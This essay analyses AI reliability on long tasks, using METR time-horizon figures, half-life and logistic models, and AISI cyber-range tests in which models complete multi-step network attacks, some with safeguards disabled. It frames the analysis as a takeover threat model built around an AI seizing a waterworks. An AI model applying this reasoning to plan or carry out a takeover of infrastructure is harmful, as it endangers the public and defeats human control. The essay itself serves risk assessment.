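METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not the AI, which is usually several times faster.

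GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

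The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

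The length of tasks that AI systems can complete reliably is also growing quickly. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80 per cent horizon for cybersecurity tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Later models exceeded that estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

These success rates already include recovery from mistakes, because METR scores the result of a task, not each step. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That ability may carry over poorly to a takeover, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work.

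### Does success have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's early results. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, or half-life. This is the sum for the 200-step plan with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the half-life and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. For Opus 4.6, a 12-hour half-life would mean 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. On a month's work of 160 hours, it would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. After four doublings of the half-life, however, the same month's work would succeed 56 per cent of the time.

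GPT-5's figures do not fit the half-life model well. With a half-life of 137 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon should be 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and it may have failed less often on long ones. METR uses an S-shaped logistic curve, in which success depends on the logarithm of the task's length. A logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives very different forecasts from the half-life model.

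| Length of task for a person | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 0.0005% | 9% |

The last row extends both curves far beyond the range where they are reliable, but it shows how much a forecast about long plans depends on the choice of curve.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises another problem for the half-life model. He reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Given GPT-5's half-life, the model predicts that the risk of failure rises from 1 to 14 per cent over that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did increase with length.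 So the time a task takes a person is an inconsistent proxy for the number of chances an AI has to make a mistake.

GPT-5's reliability also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated tries would therefore help it less than its average success rate suggests. If each try had an independent 50 per cent chance, ten tries would almost guarantee a success. But if GPT-5 never solves a third of the tasks, no number of tries can raise its success rate above about two-thirds. For the owners of the waterworks, whether the AI can take over their plant matters more than its average success rate on plans of a given length.

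### Twelve successes in a row

Tests in simulated company networks come closer to a plan of many connected steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If any failed step had ended the attempt, and steps had failed independently, a 30 per cent success rate would correspond to about 96 per cent reliability per step.

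AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, but a fault in the testing equipment stopped its twelfth.

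Runs typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra 43. The models had no set route to follow, so they formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools. A single failed experiment evidently did not end a run. Twelve successes in a row do not rule out some unreliability, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving them. But they are strong evidence that unreliable action no longer prevents the best models from completing long and difficult technical work.

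The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- One of its standard security features was off for technical reasons.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.
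- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The result falls short of even a small takeover. AISI gave the models one narrow goal, administrative control over part of a network, and a run ended when they reached it. An AI seizing power would have to keep control afterwards while people tried to remove it. At the waterworks, the engineers could disconnect the computers or work the valves by hand. A failed experiment in the test also only used up the model's time, but in a real attack it could alert the defenders.

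### Ten times the ability, half of it wasted

Sohl-Dickstein roughly defines an AI's effectiveness as its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By this formula, an AI could remain erratic and still become more dangerous as its capability grows. If its capability increased tenfold, the coherent fraction would have to fall to a tenth of its old value to cancel the gain. He suggested measuring effective capability in experiments to settle the matter.

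The formula suits work in which failed attempts don't undo successful ones. If the waterworks AI writes ten times as many programs as before and the useful share halves, it still has five times as many useful programs. But in a plan where every step must succeed, failed steps can destroy the value of the good ones. An AI that got half of its 200 steps wrong and could repair none of them would achieve nothing, however capable it was.

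Greater capability can still help with such a plan by making it shorter. Suppose a more capable AI finds a way to take over the waterworks in 20 steps instead of 200, but fails twice as often at each step, so each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Its plan works with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, which makes it about five times as likely to succeed as the 200-step plan.
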